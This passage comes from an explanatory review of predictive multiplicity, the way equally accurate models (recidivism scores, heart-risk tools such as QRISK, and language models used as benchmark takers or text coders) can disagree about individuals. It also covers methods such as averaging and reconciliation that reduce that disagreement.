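| Class balancing, such as duplicating the rarer class | A different way of preparing the same data |

Exact search finds the worst-case disagreement over a class of models, including models that no training method would reach. Retraining shows the models a developer would typically have produced, so its result depends on which choices the tester treats as typical.

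Class balancing is easy to overlook because it happens before training, but Cavus and Biecek found that it increases disagreement between models. Balancing the classes only partly, which some researchers recommend to limit side effects, did not significantly reduce disagreement in their tests at ratios of up to 1.25 to 1.

### Fixed training data underestimates conflict

Frohnapfel and colleagues used their synthetic dataset, in which half the points have a true conflict ratio of 0.5, to test how well retraining recovers a known amount of conflict. Those points form a middle cluster with random labels, between two clusters that each belong to one class. The researchers trained decision trees with varying depths, seeds and rules for choosing questions, and compared four ways of supplying the training data:

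- the same 8,000 points for all 10,000 trees;
- a bootstrap sample of 800 points for each of 200 trees;
- a bootstrap sample of 800 points for each of 10,000 trees;
- 8,000 entirely new points for each of 10,000 trees.

Trees trained on the same data gave similar predictions even in the middle cluster, so their conflict ratios were far too low. They had all learned from the same random labels, and changing their settings did little to alter what they learned. Trees trained on new data recovered the true conflict. Trees trained on bootstrap samples came close, and the pool of 200 trees did nearly as well as the pool of 10,000.

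The best tree in this test had an accuracy of 78.2%, although no model's true accuracy can exceed about 75% when half of the cases are coin tosses. The extra three points were luck, as expected when picking the best of thousands of scores on 2,000 test cases. The inflated score did little harm here because the tolerance was ten percentage points, but with a tolerance of one point it would have excluded almost every tree.

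The researchers repeated the comparison on about 1.8 million real records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, using 13 features to predict whether people were employed. For each approach, they trained 253 decision trees and tested them on 7,000 people. Training the trees on one fixed sample of 7,000 people again revealed the fewest conflicting cases and highly conflicting cases. Leaving out one feature at random for each tree helped only a little. Bootstrapping, adding noise to the features and drawing new data all revealed more conflict, and they mostly identified the same people.

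Bootstrapping even found more highly conflicting cases than new data did. This probably overstates the conflict a developer would face. The bootstrap samples contained only 2,800 or 4,200 draws from the 7,000 people, or about 2,300 or 3,200 different people after repeats, and trees trained on fewer people vary more. The ten-point tolerance was also loose. The best tree was right 77.6% of the time, so trees right only 68% of the time still qualified. But the effect of fixed training data doesn't depend on that tolerance. Frohnapfel and colleagues found the same pattern at a tolerance of two points with neural networks and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. In further tests with five types of model on other datasets, bootstrapping nearly always found more conflict than fixed data.

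Their retrained trees gave only slightly lower ambiguity than the complete lists from TreeFARMS. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 retrained trees had an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the full list of over two million. Resampling reaches only a small fraction of the good trees, but a varied sample can still find most of the ambiguous cases, because a single tree that disagrees makes a case ambiguous and many trees disagree on the same cases.

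Marx and colleagues' 1,100 regressions did much worse and revealed less than a quarter of the ambiguity. Part of the reason is probably that the training data never changed. But the two comparisons also used different kinds of model and different tolerances, so they can't establish how much of the gap comes from using the same training data.

Banerjee and colleagues retrained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, for their systems that send doubtful cases to a human expert. Here too, small pools of models sent nearly the same cases to the expert as the whole Rashomon set would have. But the researchers warn that two small pools from the same training process can still give different answers on borderline cases.

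### Which random choices matter most

Training a neural network involves several kinds of randomness, usually all controlled by a single seed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the random starting weights, the order in which the network processes the training data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step to prevent overfitting. They trained 100 networks for each source, varying only that source, and another 100 varying all three. They did this on three tabular and two image datasets with four batch sizes (the number of cases processed at each step), and measured ambiguity at tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

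On the tabular data, the starting weights mattered most. Networks with different starting weights varied more in accuracy, so fewer of them qualified as competing models, but those that qualified disagreed about more cases. Changing the data order or dropout usually gave a larger set of competing models with less disagreement. Varying all three gave results close to those from varying the starting weights alone.

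The sources differed much less on the image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, each network was right about 86% of the time, and ambiguity reached about 50%. Two such networks can disagree on at most about 28% of the photographs, so different pairs of networks must have disagreed on different photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the networks were about 93% accurate, and ambiguity was usually below 20%.

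These figures probably understate the full disagreement, because every network in a comparison learned from the same training data. The networks with varying data order or dropout also all started from one set of weights, and another starting point might have given different results. Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for tables and another for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the network explains the difference between tables and images. They chose a pool of 100 networks because the share that qualified as competing was fairly stable at that size, but a larger pool could still raise ambiguity.

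### A risk tool in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 to build possible replacements, which predict whether a person will return to prison within five years for a new crime. Their models are scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features, and the search excluded any model in which an adverse feature lowered the risk score.

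Their method falls between exact search and retraining. They used one integer program to find an accurate model, and another to search for models that were at most one percentage point worse and had similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They ran this from ten random seeds and kept 78 models. The solver ran out of time before proving any solution optimal.

On the 1,881 people released in 2019, the 78 models mostly agreed. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. The points they gave to individual features varied widely, so the models weren't near-copies of one another.

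Singh and Castillo compared this agreement with the lowest level that the models' error rates allowed. Let K be the number of models, μ the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and f the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. In the ten-case example from the previous section, K is 5 and μ is 1, so the bound is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, and the actual average was 0.68. If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the test error of the models Singh and Castillo started from, the bound is about 54%. The observed 91% is much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

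This is good evidence that accurate models of the same task don't always disagree widely, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case. Singh and Castillo searched for models with similar error rates across groups, not for models that would change a particular person's prediction. They also suggest that the requirements all the models had to meet may have made them more alike. The 78 models gave conflicting predictions for roughly 30% of people, so that figure is a minimum for the share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model. The 44% on the COMPAS data came from searching, for each person, for a model that would change their prediction, so the two figures can't show that Catalan inmates are less exposed to the choice of model than American defendants. Singh and Castillo leave that person-by-person search to future work.

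## Disagreement between medical risk scores and between language models

The competing models in the previous section mostly came from a single search or training process. But hospitals and researchers often choose between models that separate teams built with different methods, data or risk factors. These models can disagree more, and it is harder to tell whether they are equally good.

### Heart-risk scores that rank patients equally well

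Doctors in England use a tool called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. National guidelines make patients eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, if the estimate is 10% or more. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, tested how much the estimate depends on modelling decisions. They built a series of models from the records of 3.86 million patients, starting with the risk factors in QRISK2, the version then in use, and adding information at each step. They compared the models' estimates for 200,000 women and 200,000 men.

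They highlight Harrell's C, a version of AUC for data on when events happen. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher estimated risk has the event sooner. The table covers the women whose risk was between 9% and 10% under the first model.

| Model | What changes | Harrell's C, all women | Middle 95% of these women's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk factors from QRISK2 | 0.86 | 9–10% |
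| B | Adds factors from QRISK3, such as migraine and severe mental illness | 0.87 | 8.0–13.5% |
| C | Adds anxiety, alcohol abuse, recent prescriptions and others | 0.87 | 7.7–16.1% |
| D | Adds the calendar date of the assessment | 0.87 | 4.9–15.0% |
| E | Adds the region of England | 0.87 | 4.6–15.5% |
| F | Replaces averages with individual estimates where test results are missing | 0.87 | 4.4–16.3% |

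Model A's 95% confidence interval for these women was about 9.1% to 9.9%, which would make the estimate look precise. For men, every model had a Harrell's C between 0.84 and 0.85, and the range under model F was almost as wide.

Models A and F put only 3% of women on different sides of the 10% threshold, because most women's risk was far below it. The models disagreed much more about the women who might get a statin. Of the women above the threshold under model A, 13% fell below it under model F, as did 57% of those with a risk between 10% and 11% under model A.

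Some of this disagreement is between models that are not equally good. The lower end of the range dropped sharply when Pate and colleagues added the calendar date, because cardiovascular disease had been falling by about 4% a year, which halves the risk over 18 years. Models A to C do not account for this decline, so they overestimate the risk of recent patients. When Pate and colleagues applied models A and F to people registered with a doctor at the start of 2016, 57% of those above the threshold under model A fell below it under model F. Across England, that would be about 3.8 million people.

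This error barely affects Harrell's C, which depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Halving everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged but take many people off statins. Pate and colleagues caution that changes in record-keeping might explain part of the decline, but they also found the decline among people already taking statins, and English hospital data show a similar fall in heart attacks. If the decline is real, model A is worse for today's patients, and most of the 3.8 million would change category because of a mistake that a developer could correct.

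The step from model A to model B is a fairer test because it adds only the risk factors that QRISK's developers added in the next version. It still moved 21% of the women at 9–10% risk over the threshold, and the resulting range was about seven times as wide as model A's confidence interval.

### Patients who leave the data

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compared 19 techniques on the records of 3.66 million patients in England. The techniques included QRISK3, other statistical models, random forests and neural networks. Harrell's C or its equivalent was about 0.87 for all of them. But of the 223,815 test patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that threshold under another model. Of the 691,664 patients at or below 7.5%, 13.6% would move above it.

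The first figure is a poor measure of how often equally good models conflict, because the models handled incomplete (censored) records differently. Many patients move house, change doctor or die within ten years, so nobody knows whether they would have developed the disease. QRISK3 counts these patients only until they leave, whereas many of the machine-learning models assumed they stayed healthy for the full ten years.

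Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of disease over ten years, and half of them leave after two years. About 50 of the 500 who stay will develop the disease, but only about 10 of those who leave will do so before they go. A model that is trained to treat the rest of those who left as healthy has 60 cases among 1,000 people, so it estimates the risk at 6%. In the data that Li and colleagues used, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients had complete records, so the error could be much larger.

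The pattern of disagreement fits this explanation. For patients whose risk was about 10% under QRISK3, one neural network gave estimates from 2.4% to 7.2%, and one random forest gave 2.9% to 9.2%. Two other models' ranges were also entirely below QRISK3's estimate. Two unbiased models should differ in both directions. Li and colleagues also compared predictions with observed rates of disease and found that the models ignoring censoring underestimated risk. In Healey's *Do AI disease prediction models underestimate risk?*, Tjeerd van Staa, who worked on both this study and the one by Pate and colleagues, says the results surprised the team until it traced the differences to censoring.

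Bias may not explain all of the disagreement. Underestimation can't explain why 13.6% of the lower-risk patients moved up, although one of the other models, Framingham, was developed on an American population and may not suit English patients. The random forest also gave a threefold range of risks to people with nearly the same QRISK3 score. Censoring could explain part of that range, because younger patients leave more often, so a model would underestimate their risk more.

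When Li and colleagues removed the censored patients, predictions for individuals varied just as much. But removing them introduces the opposite bias. In the example, it would keep all 60 cases but drop the 490 leavers who were still healthy, giving an estimated risk of 60/510, or nearly 12%. Machine-learning methods that handle censoring would give a cleaner test, but Li and colleagues left them out because the available software couldn't process so many records.

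### What more data can settle

Censoring matters less when the outcome comes quickly. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, studied the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack in 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died. They fitted a regression model with eight risk factors, then drew 500 bootstrap samples of the same size and repeated the whole procedure on each. For a patient with a 20% risk under the original model, the new models' estimates ranged from about 15% to 25%.

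They then repeated the exercise as though they had only 500 patients, 35 of whom died. The range of estimated risks for a patient originally estimated at 20% grew to between about 0% and 80%. At a treatment threshold of 10%, some of these patients had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold if the researchers had collected a different sample. A developer who checked only AUC would have missed this instability, because the model fitted to the small sample had an AUC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 for the full data, and 95% of its bootstrap models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.82.

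This suggests that a large enough sample nearly removes the disagreement, but Riley and colleagues changed only the sample and fitted every model the same way. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, also varied how the models were built. They predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, the same task as ADNEX, with the same 10% threshold for surgery. They combined 33 ways of fitting a model, 6 ways of defining or filling in the measurements, and training patients from 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. With 100 random training samples for each combination, they built 59,400 models, which they tested on 100 patients from Leuven.

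| What varied | Training patients | Average 95% range of one patient's risk | Average share of models dissenting from the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Training sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, methods, measurements and hospital | 400 | – | 12% |
| Sample, methods, measurements and hospital | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

The last column shows the average conflict ratio. Using 25 times as much data cut this ratio from 6% to 1% when the recipe was fixed, but hardly changed it when the recipe varied. With a varying recipe, the estimates for one patient ranged over 99 points, almost the whole scale. The average AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout.

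Barreñada and colleagues say their figures are probably an underestimate, because they used the same six risk factors in every model. But the figures may be too high as a measure of multiplicity, because the study kept all 59,400 models without requiring each to score nearly as well as a baseline. A model trained on patients in Malmö may be worse for patients in Leuven, and an average AUC doesn't show how many models would have met such a requirement. Still, a hospital buying a risk score usually sees one finished model, and Barreñada and colleagues show that a confidence interval reflecting only the training sample leaves out most of the variation.

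### Language models with similar benchmark scores

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are mostly large sets of questions with known answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured how often models gave different answers on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and the version of GPQA they used has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They took the models' answers from MMLU-Pro's creators and from HELM, the collection of tests mentioned earlier.

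Among models with similar accuracy, pairs disagreed on 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of GPQA questions. The highest rates were between weaker models, which make more errors and so can differ on more questions. Among the models with accuracy above 60%, which Yang and Wang call frontier models, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% of GPQA. Accuracy varies within this group, so some of the disagreement at the upper end may reflect a gap in ability.

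The benchmark operators collected these answers from the models available at the time. The range of disagreement should shrink as models become more accurate, because two models with the same error rate can disagree on at most twice that share of questions.

Yang and Wang argue that the disagreement reflects systematic differences between models, because every model received the same prompts and the settings removed randomness from its answers. A model would therefore give the same answer if asked again, but this doesn't establish that each disagreement reflects a difference in knowledge. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability would also pick the same one every time, and a slightly different training run might have led it to pick the other.

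### Shared mistakes

Other research, including the HELM results described earlier, finds that language models resemble each other more than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Most of the 12,032 questions had ten options, so models choosing wrong answers at random would have matched only 13% of the time.

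Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. Even after allowing for company, design and size, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Shared errors can also come from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes many of those on the Colombian law test to wrong options that look attractive.

This is compatible with the disagreement that Yang and Wang found. If two models are each right on 70% of questions with ten options and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 50% of the questions. Suppose instead that they disagree on only 25%, near the middle of the frontier range, and choose the same answer half the time when both are wrong. By the formula for more than two classes, both models are then wrong on about 23% of the questions, compared with 9% under independence. Their errors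 overlap heavily, even though they disagree on a quarter of the questions.

Agreement can also cause harm when many organisations rely on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates a job market in which language models rate applicants' CVs and each firm interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of these applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference.

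### Replacing human coders in published studies

Social scientists increasingly use language models to turn text into data, for instance by scoring essays or labelling news reports. Yang and Wang re-ran the analyses of two published studies with eight language models in place of the original human coders. Anyone can download these models, which include Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-2.5-72B and two versions of OpenAI's Gpt-oss. The number before the "B" in a name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

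The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American primary schools. Trained people scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the programme raised the scores on social studies topics by 0.44 standard deviations. The effect was also positive and statistically significant with each of the eight language models' scores, but it was smaller, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones but gave only a modest estimate of the effect.

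In the second study, crowdsourced workers had labelled reports from Russia's largest state-owned television network. Their labels showed that the network was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from both versions of Gpt-oss gave the same result, but those from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one. Gemma-3-27B and Gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the reports.

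These results show that a researcher's choice of model can reverse a finding, but they aren't evidence about equally good models, because Yang and Wang didn't match the eight models on accuracy. The models range from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The human labels may also contain errors. A simulation in the same paper comes closer, because two of its "annotators" are almost equally accurate, at 93.6% and 93.8%. They read medical notes for side effects in 10,000 simulated patients, half of whom take a new antibiotic. One misses a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and almost none in the comparison group. The other misses 30% in the comparison group and few among those on the drug.

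The drug's true effect in the simulation was 1.0, on the scale that logistic regression uses. The first annotator's labels gave an estimate of 0.37, and the second's gave 1.43. A third annotator was only 85% accurate, but its mistakes were random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the truth than the other two. The error in the estimated effect depends more on which patients a model mislabels than on how many.

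### Texts that divide people

Disagreement between language models would be less worrying if it were mostly about ambiguous texts, because people would disagree about those too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with newer models than Yang and Wang had used for coding. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded the texts separately with the same instructions as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases.

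They measured disagreement among the models on each text by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. This is close to the chance that two models drawn at random give different answers. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, the measure averaged 0.075 for texts that all three coders labeled the same way and 0.250 for texts that split them. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239. The models were therefore about three times as likely to disagree on texts that split the coders as on texts the coders agreed on.

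Models disagree more often on the texts that split the coders, but there are fewer of those texts. The coders' average agreement in each study implies that they split on about 28% of all the texts. Combined with the figures above, this means that roughly 55% of the disagreement between models falls on those texts and 45% on texts that all three coders labelled alike. Some texts in the second group may be ambiguous too. If 80% of careful readers would label a text "yes", three readers chosen at random would still all agree about half the time.

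Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote one task's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several of the models agreed with people nearly as well. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions. Vague instructions evidently caused much of the disagreement in that task, for both models and people.

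In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls to seven models from different providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and asked for scores on qualities such as sentiment, political risk and integrity. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity. When both models reported being confident in their scores, the average correlation was slightly lower, at 0.48, and it fell to 0.33 as the researchers raised the confidence threshold.

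The decline does not necessarily mean that the models made larger errors, because the correlation would be lower among transcripts with similar scores even if the errors were the same size. But there is no sign that a researcher could find the doubtful cases by asking a model how sure it is. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80.

These findings are compatible because Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with people reading the same texts, while Boustanifar and Mansouri used the models' reported confidence. Models can disagree more about texts that people find ambiguous without reporting lower confidence on them.

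Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that disagreement between the models didn't predict later disagreement among financial analysts or in the stock market, so they conclude that much of it is specific to the models. But analysts were forecasting earnings and traders were setting prices. Neither group was scoring the transcripts for integrity or political risk, so they might have agreed about a company's future even if they interpreted an ambiguous answer differently.

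The studies differ on how much clear instructions help. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked the models to count names, dates, amounts and other specific terms in each transcript and divide by the number of words. Although this task was well defined, it had the lowest correlation of all, 0.23. The typical count ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also miscounted the words in the transcripts, with totals from a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. When the researchers substituted the true word count, the correlation rose to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from errors in counting words, which a simple program could have avoided but a better definition wouldn't have fixed.

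In other cases, the models cited the same evidence but scored it differently. In a 2024 call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect prices. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk of 0.75 because of the tariffs. Alibaba's model, Qwen, also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of zero. Instructions specifying whether tariffs count as a political risk might well have brought the two scores closer, as more detailed instructions did for the coders and most of the newer models in the other study.

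Boustanifar and Mansouri chose inexpensive models, as researchers processing hundreds of thousands of requests usually do. They also tried newer frontier models, which narrowed the disagreement but left it substantial. They didn't have several people score the same calls, which would have shown how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the texts and how much from the models.

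## Whether to remove the disagreement or choose among the models

Some of the disagreement between heart-risk scores and between language models came from mistakes that a developer could correct, such as counting patients as healthy when they had left the data. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that any large disagreement between models that predict probabilities can also be corrected. If two equally accurate models often give very different probabilities, at least one of them is measurably wrong, and a developer can tell which from the outcomes of the cases where they differ. The developer would then need to improve the models before choosing between them.

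### Averaging two models

The argument rests partly on a piece of algebra. Score each model by its squared error, also called the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For one case, let r<sub>A</sub> be model A's prediction minus the outcome, and r<sub>B</sub> the same for model B. The average of the two predictions is off by (r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub>)/2, and expanding the squares gives

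((r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub>)/2)² = (r<sub>A</sub>² + r<sub>B</sub>²)/2 − (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)²/4.

The outcome cancels out of r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>, which is simply the gap between the two predictions. Over all cases, therefore,

squared error of the average = (error of A + error of B)/2 − D/4,

where D is the mean squared gap between the models' predictions. If both models have an error of 0.20 and D is 0.08, their average has an error of 0.18. Whenever two equally accurate models give different probabilities, averaging them produces a better model.

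The 400 loan applicants from an earlier section show how this works. One model based its predictions only on whether an applicant had a job, and the other only on whether the applicant had savings. Each group in the table contains 100 people.

| Applicants with | True repayment rate | Job model | Savings model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
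| Job only | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Savings only | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Squared error** | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The models' predictions differ by 40 percentage points on half of the applicants, so D is 0.08 and averaging lowers the error by 0.02. A model that predicted the true rate for each group would have an error of 0.17.

Combining models can also help when they give only yes-or-no answers. A majority vote of the four tied linear classifiers in Marx and colleagues' 100-point dataset is right on all 100 points, which no linear classifier can match. But such a gain isn't guaranteed. If two yes-or-no models are each wrong on 10% of cases and disagree on 20%, their average is 0.5 on every disputed case, which lowers the squared error from 0.10 to 0.05. A bank, however, has to approve or refuse each loan. If it tosses a coin for each disputed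 case, it will be wrong on half of them on average, or 10% of all cases, the same error rate as either model alone.

### Reconciliation step by step

Averaging treats the midpoint between two predictions as the best guess. Reconciliation, the method of Roth and colleagues, uses outcomes to check. The developer first chooses a gap γ, above which two probabilities count as disagreeing, and a share α of cases on which some disagreement is acceptable. (Roth and colleagues write the gap as ε, which here already stands for the error tolerance.) The procedure then has four steps:

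1. Find the cases where the two predictions differ by more than γ, and split them into those where A's prediction is higher and those where B's is higher.
2. In each of these two groups, compare the share of positive outcomes with each model's average prediction.
3. Find the model and group with the largest error, counting both the size of the group and the square of the model's error there. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group so that their average matches the outcomes.
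4. Repeat until the models differ by more than γ on less than a share α of cases.

This always yields a correction. If the models disagree on a share α of cases, one of the two groups contains at least half of them. In that group, one model's average prediction is more than γ above the other's, so the true average can't be within γ/2 of both. Shifting the worse model's predictions there to match the true average lowers its squared error by the group's share of all cases times the square of the shift, which is at least (α/2) × (γ/2)² = αγ²/8. The published procedure rounds each shift, which reduces the guaranteed gain to αγ²/16.

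Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most

(error of A + error of B) × 16 / (αγ²).

When the procedure stops, each model is at least as accurate as it was at the start, and the two models' predictions differ by more than γ on fewer than a fraction α of the cases.

With the gap set to 10 points, reconciliation takes four rounds on the loan applicants. Two rounds move both models' predictions to 50% for applicants with only a job, and the other two do the same for applicants with only savings. Both models then match the last column of the table. Reconciliation and averaging give the same result here only because the true rate is halfway between the predictions. If 65% of applicants with only a job repaid, averaging would still predict 50% for them. Reconciliation would raise the savings model's prediction to 65% and leave the job model's at 70%, since a gap of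 five points doesn't count as a disagreement.

The outcomes have to come from cases that neither model was trained on. Roth and colleagues show that the number of cases needed doesn't depend on how complex the models are and is about 1/(α³γ²), ignoring constants and logarithms. With α at 5% and γ at 20 points, that is 200,000 cases, compared with 500 to estimate the average outcome to the same precision in a single group that makes up 5% of cases. They call this a remarkably small amount of data, which is reasonable for a credit bureau but not for a hospital with a few thousand records. The figure is for the worst case, and a smaller dataset may be enough in practice.

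The method also extends to many rival models. The developer sets aside one sample of outcomes, and anyone can challenge the model by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong. If the group and the error are both large enough, the developer corrects the model. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least a set amount, so only a limited number of challenges can succeed, and the same sample can be used to test a very large number of them.

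### Tests of reconciliation

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) were the first to implement the reconciliation procedure, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They used five datasets, including COMPAS and records on income and credit, and built pairs of models that had squared errors within 0.05 of each other but disagreed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. Reconciliation finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. On separate test data, the share of cases with a disagreement almost always fell to zero.

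Zero disagreement in this experiment means that the models' predictions for the same person never differed by more than 20 percentage points. One model could still give an applicant a 41% chance of repaying and the other 59%, so a bank with a 50% threshold would reach opposite decisions depending on which model it used. Behzad and colleagues point to a variant by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on the best decision for each person.

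When there are more than two models, the result can depend on the order in which they are reconciled. Behzad and colleagues reconciled two models, kept one of them, reconciled it with the next, and so on through the set. On the Adult income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On COMPAS, some orders led to ambiguity and discrepancy more than 10 percentage points higher than others. A developer who uses this method to avoid an arbitrary choice of model therefore still has to pick an order arbitrarily. The method had lower squared error than a majority vote, but votes are all zeros and ones, which squared error penalises heavily. When the target was a number instead of a class, the researchers compared reconciliation with plain averaging, which sometimes did better.

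Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tested a modified version on larger sets of models. For each of four datasets, they trained many classifiers of five types, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks, and kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on validation data. Their procedure starts with the pairs that disagree most. It shifts the worse model in each pair towards a mixture of the observed outcomes and the average prediction of all 25 models, and keeps the change only if it lowers that model's error on the disputed validation cases.

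The table shows results averaged over ten random splits of the data. A disagreement here is a gap of more than five points, a much stricter standard than Behzad and colleagues used. The accuracy figures are percentage changes relative to averaging the 25 original models.

| Dataset | Fall in disagreement rate | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 99.7% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
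| COMPAS (rearrest) | 99.8% | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Folk Mobility (moved home) | 90.5% | +1.0% | −0.1% |
| Folk Travel (long commute) | 96.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy, but it clearly beat the best single model on accuracy in only one of the four datasets. The average width of the viable prediction range fell less, by 70% to 90%, so a few models still gave unusual predictions. Part of the agreement comes from the method, because pulling models towards their common average brings them together whether or not the outcomes support that average. The fall in disagreement therefore overstates how many errors the procedure found.

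### Agreement without reconciliation

A developer might also reach agreement by training better models in the first place. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the averaging identity in reverse. Rearranged, it gives the disagreement in terms of errors:

D = 2 × (error of A + error of B − 2 × error of their average).

If averaging two models would barely reduce the error, their predictions must already be close. The average of two decision trees of a given depth is itself a tree of at most twice that depth, and the average of two neural networks is a network of twice the size. So if A and B are each the best possible for their size, D is at most four times the reduction in squared error from doubling the size. If doubling the size would reduce the squared error by 0.005, D is at most 0.02, and the typical gap between two independently trained models is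 at most about 14 points. If it would reduce the error by only 0.001, the gap is at most about 6 points.

The same limit holds on average for stacking, which combines many separately trained models by regression. For gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small corrections one after another, the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of corrections. A developer can check how close a model is to agreement by training models of increasing size and stopping when the error on held-out data levels off.

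These results seem to conflict with *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022), which argues that more flexible and accurate models can disagree more because their predictions depend more on which sample they were trained on. The conclusions differ because Eaton and colleagues assume that training gets close to the best model of a given size for the whole population, which requires plenty of data, whereas Black and colleagues are concerned with models that are still far from the best possible. With a few thousand records, a larger network may well increase the disagreement.

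Agreement on probabilities is also weak evidence of accuracy. Eaton and colleagues give the example of stacks drawn from base models that are nearly all useless, with a rare one that is perfect. Small stacks almost never include the perfect model, so they agree with one another but all perform poorly.

### Cases that are coin flips

Cases that nobody could predict are the hardest test of the claim that disagreement means unfinished modelling. They made up half the points in Frohnapfel and colleagues' synthetic data. Suppose one model gives all these cases a probability of 40% and another gives them 60%. Each model has a squared error of 0.26 on them, while the average of their predictions, 50%, has an error of 0.25, the lowest possible. The claim therefore holds for probabilities even here, since both models are measurably wrong and a developer could correct them.

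Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, except on cases that are no more predictable than a coin toss. Two models can give opposite yes-or-no answers to all of those cases and be equally accurate.

Agreeing on a 50% threshold doesn't remove the arbitrariness either, because at any threshold a tiny difference in the estimate can decide who gets a loan. With the 10% threshold for ADNEX, operating and not operating are equally good for women whose risk is exactly 10%. Any rule for these women is arbitrary, however well the model estimates their risk.

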